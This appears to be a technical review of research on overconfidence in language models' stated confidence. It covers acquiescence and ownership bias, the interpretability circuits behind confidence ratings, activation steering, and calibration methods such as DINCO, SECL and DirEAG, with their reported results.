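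There is also evidence against models having a general preference for anything in the assistant's turn. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues tested whether 52 models rely more on information from the user or from their own earlier turns. Instruction-tuned open models relied significantly more on information from the user. A model that does this could still overrate its own answers, because relying on information is different from rating an answer.

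Advice produces another pattern that sycophancy alone doesn't explain. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on latitudes, when the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far. Sycophancy alone should have produced an overreaction to both. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses follow-up questions that ask a model to elaborate without expressing agreement or disagreement, so any change in confidence can't be deference to the user's opinion.

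Unlike all these effects, suggestibility in people can alter memories. A model's weights don't change when it reads a prompt, so a suggestion about 1980 has no effect on a separate prompt about 1990. The model can therefore accept both years, whereas a person who had accepted the first would probably notice the conflict. Ownership bias has a human parallel in choice-supportive bias, where people become more convinced of an option after choosing it.

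### A habit of saying yes

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and one estimate of the effect is about 10%. A similar tendency in language models would raise P(True) for every answer, because P(True) is the relative probability of "Yes". Unlike suggestibility, it would not change how the model rates the claim.

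Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this habit and reports a bias in the opposite direction. The models judged legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option, such as "Void", in the neutral prompt. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

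The neutral prompt may not be a fair baseline, though, because its first option was always the one that later became "yes". A model that favors the first option would choose it too often, and would then seem to shift toward "no" when the options were no longer listed.

Braun's counts allow a comparison that doesn't use this baseline. A consistent model should say "yes" either when asked if it agrees with a statement or when asked if it disagrees, but not both. Its two counts of "yes" over the 3,394 English items should therefore add up to 3,394. A bias toward "no" would make the sum smaller.

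| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree …?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree …?" | Sum as a share of 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2,279 | 2,004 | 126% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 1,416 | 2,660 | 120% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 2,557 | 1,789 | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1,289 | 3,125 | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 98% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o has almost no bias. In the disagreement prompt, "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option, and all five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option in the neutral prompt. Braun reaches the opposite conclusion about the disagreement prompt by comparing its "no" answers with the neutral answers for the second option. The new sums aren't conclusive either, because "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is awkward and models may misread it.

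Even if the bias toward "no" is real, it can coexist with high P(True) scores. The models could check the statement against the legal texts in the prompt, whereas a model asked about an obscure birth year has only its memory. The texts were also in the prompt when Qwen3.8-27B leaned toward "no" in the tests by Li and colleagues. A bias toward "no" on trivia would make totals above 100% more surprising, because some other effect would have to outweigh it.

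A bias toward "yes" could raise P(True) totals, but it can't explain the totals from written percentages, because a model that writes a percentage doesn't have to say yes or no. On MMLU, written percentages produced the highest totals of the three methods, 243% and 315%.

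## What inside the network raises the reported number?

When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation behind a stated confidence and change parts of it. A language model processes text in layers made up of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks process the information at each token separately. Each of these components produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and adds it to a running total for that token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's total into a score for every possible next token.

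A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces most of one behavior. To test whether a component belongs to it, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy the component's activation from one run into the other. If the output shifts toward the other prompt's output, the component contributes to some of the difference between the two outputs. Researchers can also remove a component's contribution, often by replacing its activation with an average over many prompts. Both methods test whether the component has a causal effect on the output. A probe, a simple classifier or regression fitted to the activations, shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use.

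### Replacing a wrong answer with the true one

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues used these methods on two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the correct one. For example, when a model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed it to "politician" in the copy.

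Just before the model wrote its rating, the researchers measured the average logit of six high numbers, from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six low numbers, from 0 to 30. (A logit is the raw score of a possible next token, before the model converts it to a probability.) A large positive difference means the model strongly favors a high rating. When the researchers swapped in the true answer, the change in this difference correlated with the change in the written rating, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

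The true answer raised the score in some cases, made little difference in others, and sharply lowered it in the rest. Zhao and colleagues traced the circuit only where it sharply lowered the score, because opposite effects would have canceled out in the averages. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the drop and kept the top 3,000, out of 527,743 in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama. Removing these 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the score on the two question sets they tested.

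Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP blocks in the last third of the network, and in Llama they included two attention heads near the middle. Eight of Qwen's top ten components and seven of Llama's were the same across all three question sets. The circuit overlapped little with the one that produces the answer. In Qwen, they shared only about three of their top ten components.

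The selection of cases limits what this circuit can explain. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the true answer raised Qwen's confidence, the top ten components were all different from the first ten. So the model seems to have other components that do respond to the truth, at least on some questions.

### Inserting other answers

A further test comes closest to showing how the circuit treats a presented claim. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute and traced the circuit again each time:

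| Substitute | Example | Average change in score | Components shared with the original top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, so the circuit doesn't detect whether the answer is true. It also doesn't respond equally to every answer in the prompt, since the score was lower with "priest" than with "architect". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true." Every answer appeared in the assistant's turn, so position can't explain the drop, though it might in tests of ownership bias.

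But how the researchers chose their cases may explain much of this pattern. They looked for questions on which the model gave its own answer far more confidence than the true one. This favors answers with unusually high scores, and almost any replacement for such an answer will score lower. The size of the drops suggests that the controls used these same questions. On questions chosen less selectively, Kim and Kang's models were much more confident in plausible wrong answers than in unrelated ones, whereas "priest" and "board game" scored about equally low with Qwen.

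The test also doesn't measure how much confidence "priest" gained from appearing in the prompt. The model could be far less confident in "priest" than in "architect" and still be overconfident in "priest".

### Lower confidence or better confidence?

Zhao and colleagues next tried to correct the ratings by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. For each of the top ten components, they calculated the average difference between its activation with the model's wrong answer in the prompt and its activation with the true one. They then subtracted a fraction of this difference on every question, including those the model had answered correctly. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions:

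| Model | Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The improvements in ECE are large, but constant ratings can also have a low ECE, and the study doesn't report an AUC. The two measures in the table still give a good indication of whether the steered ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model states the same confidence *c* on every question and gets a share *a* of them right, then

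ECE = |*c* − *a*| and Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

For Qwen at strength 0.8, both measures are 0.170, which is what they would be if its stated confidence were nearly 0% on every question and 17% of its answers were right. With that accuracy, a constant stated confidence of 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen's score at strength 0.5 was slightly better than that, so its ratings still separated right from wrong answers somewhat.

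At steering strengths 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, Llama's scores are consistent with an accuracy of about 20% and a rating that doesn't change between questions. Always stating 20% would give a Brier score of 0.160, almost the same as Llama's 0.161 at strength 0.6. Llama's very low ECE of 0.020 therefore probably comes from ratings that hardly vary between questions. The weaker steering had a higher ECE but kept more of the useful variation. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Qwen's best Brier score after steering was 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

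Steering strength can also vary by question. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to a model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations, so the model's stated confidence seems to depend little on the information it has about its own accuracy. The researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the rating toward it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the model was rating its chance of solving a problem, with no candidate answer in the prompt, so this method, like P(IK), can't compare the answers 1980 and 1990.

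### Stored confidence or confidence on request

A model might evaluate an answer only when asked about its confidence, or it might evaluate every answer automatically and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these accounts mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt gave a trivia question, an answer and a line break, then asked for a rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating.

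Pushing the model's activations at the line break toward high or low confidence markedly raised or lowered the rating. This should have had no effect if the model computed confidence only on request. The same push at the token just after the line break did nothing. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. This order suggests that the model forms an evaluation by the line break and retrieves it when it has to write the rating.

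Kumaran and colleagues then took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the input for each answer token with an average over other questions. Confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none. In another test, they moved the line-break activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, and one from a high-confidence question raised it, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. To control for general disruption, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence.

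The researchers also blocked information flow between particular tokens. In a short version of the prompt, preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed up to 21%. In the longer prompt, where information can also travel through the many tokens in between, preventing every later token from drawing on the last token of the answer changed 50% of the ratings, but only 20% if the line break could still draw on it.

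These results support the stored account but do not rule out others. Restoring one activation recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues regard storage as the main route to a rating, but not the only one. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. But in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, removing the activation at the line break had no effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning contained the same information.

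### An answer that the model only reads

In these experiments, the researchers pasted the model's answer from an earlier run into a new prompt, so the model formed its evaluation while reading the answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because a network's activations depend only on the preceding text, whoever wrote it. Consistent with this, when Kim and Kang gave other models their own answers back, the models' stated confidence changed by at most 2.2 points.

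If the stored account is right, the same should happen with a claim the model didn't write. A model that reads "Candidate answer: 1980" would evaluate the year before it reached any question about confidence. Words before the year, such as "Your answer" or "A user suggests", could change that evaluation, while words after it could change only how the model turns the evaluation into a number. If the model instead computed confidence only when asked, the question itself could raise confidence in 1980, and a better-worded question might prevent this.

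The wording of the request for a rating, which comes after the answer, does have some effect. When Zhao and colleagues changed it, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, but the average drop after a swap to the true answer ranged from 3.35 to 10.63. The components they found act at the final token, just before the rating, so they may belong to the stage that turns a stored evaluation into a number, although the two studies mostly used different models.

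Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B on answers it had not written. GPT-4o supplied three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions. Gemma judged whether each answer was correct and rated its confidence in it.

| Wrong answer shown | Share accepted as correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | n/a |
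| Plausible | 31% | 31% |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 12% |
| Unrelated | 2% | 6% |

The researchers fitted a probe to Gemma's own answers, using the activations at the line break. The probe also predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong substitutes (AUC 0.84), so Gemma seems to evaluate other people's answers in much the same way as its own. Presenting an answer wasn't enough to make Gemma confident, since it rejected nearly all the unrelated answers.

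Gemma's higher confidence in its own wrong answers than in the substitutes may not be due to ownership bias. Its own wrong answers came only from questions where it didn't have the right answer, while the substitutes also covered the many questions it could answer, where they were easier to reject. The label also changed from "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer" for the substitutes. Suggestibility should appear mainly on questions that Gemma can't answer, so these averages may hide it. A simple test would be to compare Gemma's confidence in plausible substitutes between questions it had answered correctly and questions it hadn't.

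### What the stored evaluation measures

The evaluation at the line break may reflect whether the model will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later choose between giving each answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the line break, before the model had seen the prompt offering this choice, predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.94 but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. Across eight models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUC.

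Such a signal could be high for a false claim that the model is likely to accept. But Kumaran tested only the models' own answers, so the result doesn't show that reading someone else's claim makes a model more likely to stand by it.

With multiple-choice questions, a confidence signal can form before the model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Activations at the end of the question, before the list of options, explained almost none. Reading the options therefore produced the signal. But the signal could be low as well as high, so this isn't evidence that reading an option makes the model more confident in it.

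### The effect of the claim's presence

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Kumaran and colleagues showed that the mere presence of a claim drives the components they found. Zhao and colleagues always included an answer in the prompt and changed only which answer it was. Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answers, which comes closer to a prompt with no claim, and confidence collapsed. But they used only answers that the model had rated highly, and the model may have treated the scrambled text as a nonsensical answer. In contrast, Seo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still rated meaningless padding highly on trivia.

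The random-draw experiment with birth years could fill this gap if researchers also copied activations between the prompt that mentions a draw of 1980 and the one that mentions a draw of 1990. This would show which components, if any, respond to the extra mention.

The components that make a model adopt a suggestion may also differ from those that set its confidence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested six models, each in a base and a tuned version, on prompts with a cue that could change the answer. An activation pattern that separated cases where the model followed the cue from cases where it didn't also predicted whether the model would follow the cue in new cases. A pattern that separated high from low confidence on prompts without a cue predicted this barely better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.53.

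Steering gave a similar result in the tuned version of Gemma-2-9b. Changing the activations along the confidence pattern moved the model's confidence by up to 41 points but changed how often it gave in by at most 3 points. The two aren't fully separate, since raising the base version's confidence from 21% to 33% reduced how often it gave in from 70% to 55%. These tests measured confidence on prompts without a cue, so they don't show how confident a model becomes in the answer a cue suggests.

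## Can the bias be corrected?

Steering requires access to a model's internals, but most users can change only the question. The simplest change is to show the model the alternative answers before it states its confidence. A model that is shown both 1980 and 1990 as possible answers may take into account that they can't both be right.

### Showing the alternatives together

In top-K prompting, one of the methods Tian and colleagues tested, a model gives in a single reply its K best guesses and the probability that each is correct. A program then takes the guess with the highest probability as the answer. For Kang's birth year, the model might write 1980 (35%), 1982 (25%) and 1990 (20%). The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering other answers.

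Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, supplied the alternatives instead of asking for them. Nine models first answered questions freely and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. They then answered the same questions with four options, which were the right answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written. These are some of the results:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free answer | ECE, four options |
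|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 70B, SimpleQA | 12.7% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

The drops in ECE on SimpleQA are large, but they are weak evidence of any change in the models' stated confidence. The task became much easier because the options always included the right answer and the prompt guaranteed this. Across the nine models, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 41 points on average and ECE fell by 0.43. If the models' stated confidence had stayed the same, the rise in accuracy alone would have produced nearly all of that drop. Outside a test, nobody can give the model a list that is sure to contain the right answer.

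GPT-4o's calibration on TriviaQA got slightly worse. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence on questions that were already easy. That can't be the whole explanation. Only 4.5% of its answers were wrong, and overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than that share, so at least 0.038 of the 0.083 ECE must come from underconfidence.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin object to joint lists for a different reason. A model can use arithmetic to make the listed confidences add up, which hides a total that could have warned of a wrong answer. They compared top-K prompting, with ten guesses, to asking about each answer separately and dividing each confidence by the total. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, the ECE was 0.240 for plain P(True), 0.341 for top-K and 0.171 after division. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the figures were 0.547, 0.338 and 0.213, respectively.

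The last GPT-4.1 figure comes from written percentages, which don't require token probabilities. The first comes from P(True), so part of the difference between them may be due to the change of format. Top-K also isn't always worse than division. For Llama-3.2-3B on trivia, Top-K had an ECE of 0.146, compared with 0.168 after division.

A joint list can work better if the model reasons before writing it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) asked models to think through all the possible answers and give them probabilities that sum to 1, with "None of the above" covering anything not on the list. On two sets of open questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.277 for a single answer with a confidence, 0.186 for two guesses, and 0.100 for the full distribution. The corresponding AUCs were 0.679, 0.705 and 0.718.

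Removing the instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 raised the ECE to 0.175. Dividing the unconstrained numbers by their sum lowered the ECE to 0.125 but cut the AUC from 0.733 to 0.674. For GPT-4.1, the division worked better when the model did it while reasoning than when a program did it afterwards. For Qwen3-4B, the program's division gave a slightly lower ECE than the model's own, but again a lower AUC. The probabilities in each list came from a single reply, so the experiment doesn't test division over separate prompts. It does show that a list can be useful even if its total no longer reveals incoherence.

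Asking a model to list guesses without reasoning can sharply lower its accuracy on mathematics. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, report that Mistral-7B solved 52.6% of the school problems in GSM8K with an ordinary prompt and 7.3% with a top-K prompt, presumably because the second prompt made it guess five answers without working any out.

### How DINCO works

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's own method is DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence. It combines two estimates of confidence, one from judging answers and one from producing them:

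1. The model writes a main answer and, in the standard version, five distractors. It then states its confidence in each of them in a separate prompt.
2. A program adds up the confidences, giving less weight to duplicates and to answers that could be true alongside the main one.
3. The program divides the confidence in the main answer by this total, or by 1 if the total is below 1. The result is the normalized verbalized confidence.
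4. The model answers the question five more times, with some randomness. Self-consistency is the share of the six answers, including the main one, that match the main answer.
5. The final confidence is the average of the results of steps 3 and 4.

As a formula, with *s*(*m*) for the stated confidence in the main answer *m*,

DINCO = ½ × *s*(*m*) / max(1, total) + ½ × self-consistency

The limit in step 3 prevents the method from raising a stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 20% to its main answer and 10% to all the distractors together. Without the limit, dividing by the total of 0.3 would turn 20% into 67%, even though the original 20% implies that the answer is probably wrong. The limit also means that the method can't correct a model that is underconfident.

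In the question about Carla's cello case, dividing Qwen3-8B's confidence in "A gun" by the total lowers it from 1.00 to 0.17 (1.00 / 5.91). That is a reasonable estimate, because a model that is just as sure of a bomb and a stash of drugs has little basis for confidence in any of them. But "A gun" was arguably right, and a user who rejected every answer below 50% would have discarded it.

Self-consistency can restore some of the lost confidence. If the model had answered "A gun" in all five repeats, averaging would have raised the figure from 0.17 to 0.58.

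Wang and Stengel-Eskin average the two estimates because writing and judging can favor different answers. For Qwen3-8B, writing and judging favored the same answer on only 592 of the 1,000 trivia questions. The estimates also fail in different ways. If a model accepts every number of years for the Mufti of Tunisia, its judgments don't favor any of them, but it may still write one number more often than the others. If a model has a misconception, it may write the same wrong answer every time, which gives a self-consistency of 1, but its confidence in the alternatives could still reveal some doubt.

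All the candidates appear in the user's turn, so DINCO already includes the remedy for ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose.

### Results

Wang and Stengel-Eskin allowed ten calls per question for each method based on repeated answers or distractors. In the table, "plain" means P(True) for the main answer, and "division" means normalized verbalized confidence without self-consistency. BioASQ is a set of questions from biomedical experts.

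| Model and task | ECE, plain | ECE, self-consistency | ECE, division | ECE, DINCO | AUC, plain | AUC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
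| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.433 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.076 | 0.625 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B, biographies | 0.527 | 0.197 | 0.123 | 0.172 | 0.683 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioASQ | 0.255 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.071 | 0.801 | 0.822 |

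DINCO has the lowest ECE of the four methods in eight of the ten rows. Its AUC is always higher than that of plain P(True), though only by 0.001 for Qwen3-32B on trivia, so DINCO does more than lower scores generally.

DINCO also separates accurate biographies from inaccurate ones better than the other methods do. For Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between a biography's average confidence and its share of correct claims was −0.08 with plain P(True), 0.63 with self-consistency and 0.72 with DINCO.

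On short questions, DINCO's strongest competitor overall was a very simple measure, the probability that the model gives to the text of its own answer. DINCO's average ECE was lower by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA. But the answer's own probability had a slightly higher AUC for GPT-4.1 (0.800 against 0.786) and a much lower ECE for Qwen3-1.7B (0.104 against 0.177). This measure doesn't suit biographies, where the same fact can be worded in many ways and each wording has its own probability.

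With Qwen3-8B on trivia, DINCO at ten calls was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100 samples, which used 7.6 times as much computation. DINCO also had far less saturation. Two randomly chosen answers had different scores 67.0% of the time with plain P(True), 83.2% with 100-sample self-consistency, and 99.8% with DINCO. Random noise would also break ties, so fewer ties are an improvement only because DINCO's AUC was higher too.

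At equal budgets, DINCO uses 32% more computation than self-consistency because the model has to judge each distractor after writing it. A variant reduces the extra computation to 10% by asking for a "Yes" or "No" in the same conversation, right after the model writes the distractor. This places the distractors in the assistant's turn, where models tend to overrate answers. With this variant, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.109 for Qwen3-8B, and AUC fell for all four of the smaller models, for example from 0.817 to 0.772 for Gemma-3-4B.

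The small language-inference model that computes the weights uses less than 1% of the computation, but the method depends on it. Without the weights, DINCO's ECE for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.097 to 0.130 and its AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.810. Division alone, without the weights, did worse than no correction. The choice of inference model matters much less, as DINCO's ECE stayed between 0.088 and 0.108 with four different ones.

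### Where the correction falls short

For Qwen3-32B, division alone raised the ECE from 0.153 to 0.194, even though the AUC improved from 0.862 to 0.880. Since division can only lower confidence, it probably pushed the confidence in right answers below their true chance of being right.

Saturation makes this likely. Near the top of the scale, large differences in the model's preference become tiny differences in probability, which have little effect when the probabilities are divided by their total. Suppose a capable model gives 0.999 to the right answer and 0.9 and 0.8 to two rivals. Dividing by the total, 2.699, leaves the right answer with 0.37. In odds, the model's preference was much stronger, at 999 to 1 for the right answer against 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the rivals. If each answer got its share of the summed odds, the right one would get 0.99.

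With Qwen3-1.7B, averaging the two estimates gave worse calibration than division alone. Division had an ECE of 0.084, self-consistency had 0.233, and the combination had 0.177. The small model often repeated its wrong answers, so self-consistency brought back some of the overconfidence that division had removed. The same happened with Gemma-3-4B on biographies, where the ECE rose from 0.123 to 0.172. A user without labeled questions can't know in advance which estimate to trust.

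DINCO's weakest results came from the version that uses written percentages instead of token probabilities. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this version had an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.644 for plain P(True). Self-consistency, which also works without token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.750. Averaging self-consistency with DINCO's divided percentages lowered the ECE from 0.220 to 0.161 but removed most of self-consistency's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging reduced the AUC less, from 0.748 to 0.697.

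GPT-4.1's answers about the mufti suggest why. All ten percentages it wrote were 80% or 100%, so division turned the 100% for its main answer into 10%. When a model gives nearly the same high score to every answer, the divided score depends mainly on how many distinct answers are on the list, which may have little to do with whether the main answer is right.

Here is how that can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives 100% to every answer on two questions:

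| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that match the main answer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Distractors | Five real rivals | One real rival, four rewordings of the main answer |
| Total confidence | 6 | 2 |
| Confidence after division | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| DINCO | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Self-consistency favors the answer to question 1, while DINCO favors the answer to question 2 because its list happened to contain more rewordings. P(True) is less affected by this because it can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas written percentages cluster at a few round numbers.

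Questions with several right answers are a further difficulty for DINCO, because it assumes that the alternatives compete. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers went from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its self-consistency fell from 51.3% to 35.9% and its top-K confidence fell from 81.9% to 56.9%. The researchers didn't test DINCO, but half of its score is self-consistency. The other half would also fall if the inference model treated two right answers as competing, as it did with the gun and the bomb.

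### Tests and new methods in 2026

An independent test of DINCO gave mixed results. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, SECL, on 2,000 questions about mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They also tested a simpler form of division without language-inference weights or self-consistency. It uses the listed options as distractors for multiple-choice questions, and the model writes four distractors for the others. The table shows the ECE, with the AUC in parentheses. "Plain" means the confidence the model wrote with its answer.

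| Model | Plain | Simple division | DINCO | SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.170 (0.510) | 0.065 (0.694) | 0.101 (0.762) | 0.050 (0.587) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.225 (0.684) | 0.120 (0.718) | 0.117 (0.756) | 0.083 (0.643) |
| Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8B) | 0.251 (0.600) | 0.154 (0.675) | 0.110 (0.749) | 0.110 (0.521) |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.256 (0.558) | 0.141 (0.650) | 0.408 (0.566) | 0.056 (0.548) |

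DINCO had the best AUC on three of the four models, but on Gemma its ECE was far worse than with no correction. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to the language-inference weights. The weights can't be the whole cause, because they change only the confidence in an answer, and accuracy on Gemma also fell, from 51.6% to 32.7%. They note that their DINCO setup took the main answer from beam search, which lowered accuracy on all four models by 11 to 19 points. If Gemma was overconfident throughout, its average confidence with DINCO was about 73.5%, or about 41 points above its accuracy. At its usual accuracy, the same confidence would have been only about 22 points too high.

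The simple division works well here, probably because most of the questions were multiple-choice. Their options exclude one another and include the right answer, as the theory behind division requires, so weights are unnecessary. For Llama 3.2, division lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.161 to 0.065. However, the method has a setting for each model family that controls how strongly differences in P(True) count, and Hedna and colleagues chose its value in exploratory runs.

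SECL trains the model to state more accurate confidence without computing the divided P(True) for every question. When the type of question seems to change, SECL computes the divided P(True) for the next 50 questions and adjusts a small set of added weights to move the model's stated confidence toward it. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions and used less than half as much compute as DINCO.

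SECL's low ECE is less impressive when SECL is compared with stating the same confidence for every question. Llama 3.2 answered 57.7% of the questions correctly under SECL, so always stating 57.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.244. SECL scored 0.241, which is only slightly better. For Phi, SECL scored 0.251, which is worse than the 0.223 a constant would have scored. DINCO did clearly better than a constant on three of the models. On Llama 3.2, which was less accurate under DINCO than under SECL, DINCO scored 0.207 and a constant equal to that lower accuracy would have scored 0.249.

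DirEAG instead handles missing answers by adding a "null state", in which none of the proposed answers is right. It asks the same question with five prompts ranging from cautious to confident, and collects an answer and a confidence from each. Each confidence counts partly as evidence for its answer and partly as evidence for the null state. In a simplified version, suppose all five replies give the same answer with 30% confidence. The answer gets 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units of evidence and the null state gets 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, so the answer's final confidence is 1.5 / 5 = 30%. Without the null state, its final confidence would be 100%.

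The full method learns from problems with known answers how much to trust each prompt and how to adjust its scale. With Qwen2.5-7B on a hard set of mathematics problems, it had an ECE of 0.056, compared with 0.595 for plain stated confidence and 0.213 for self-consistency. On the easier GSM8K problems, self-consistency was better (0.017 against 0.028). Xu and colleagues describe DINCO as complementary but didn't test it. A comparison would have to account for the fact that DirEAG needs labeled problems and DINCO doesn't.

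DINCO takes half of its score from a model's judgments of its own answers and half from sampling, and these equal weights may also be wrong for some tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested four models on questions about tables. It found an average AUC of 0.62 for methods in which a model judges its own answer, and 0.81 for methods that compare repeated answers. One Gemini model's P(True) scores had an AUC of 0.423, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

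### What better calibration proves about the cause

A correction designed for suggestibility can work even if suggestibility didn't cause the overconfidence, because almost any method that lowers confidence will improve the ECE of a badly overconfident model. Isotonic regression, for example, assumes nothing about why the scores were too high. It replaces each level of stated confidence with the share of right answers at that level on a set of labeled questions, without changing the order of the levels. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, which is lower than DINCO achieved in any of its tests.

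Confidence scores with similar ECE can also differ in how useful they are. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost the same ECE for stated confidence (0.036) and for agreement between repeated answers (0.043). Yet agreement did more than twice as well on a measure of how well scores sort questions into groups with different accuracy.

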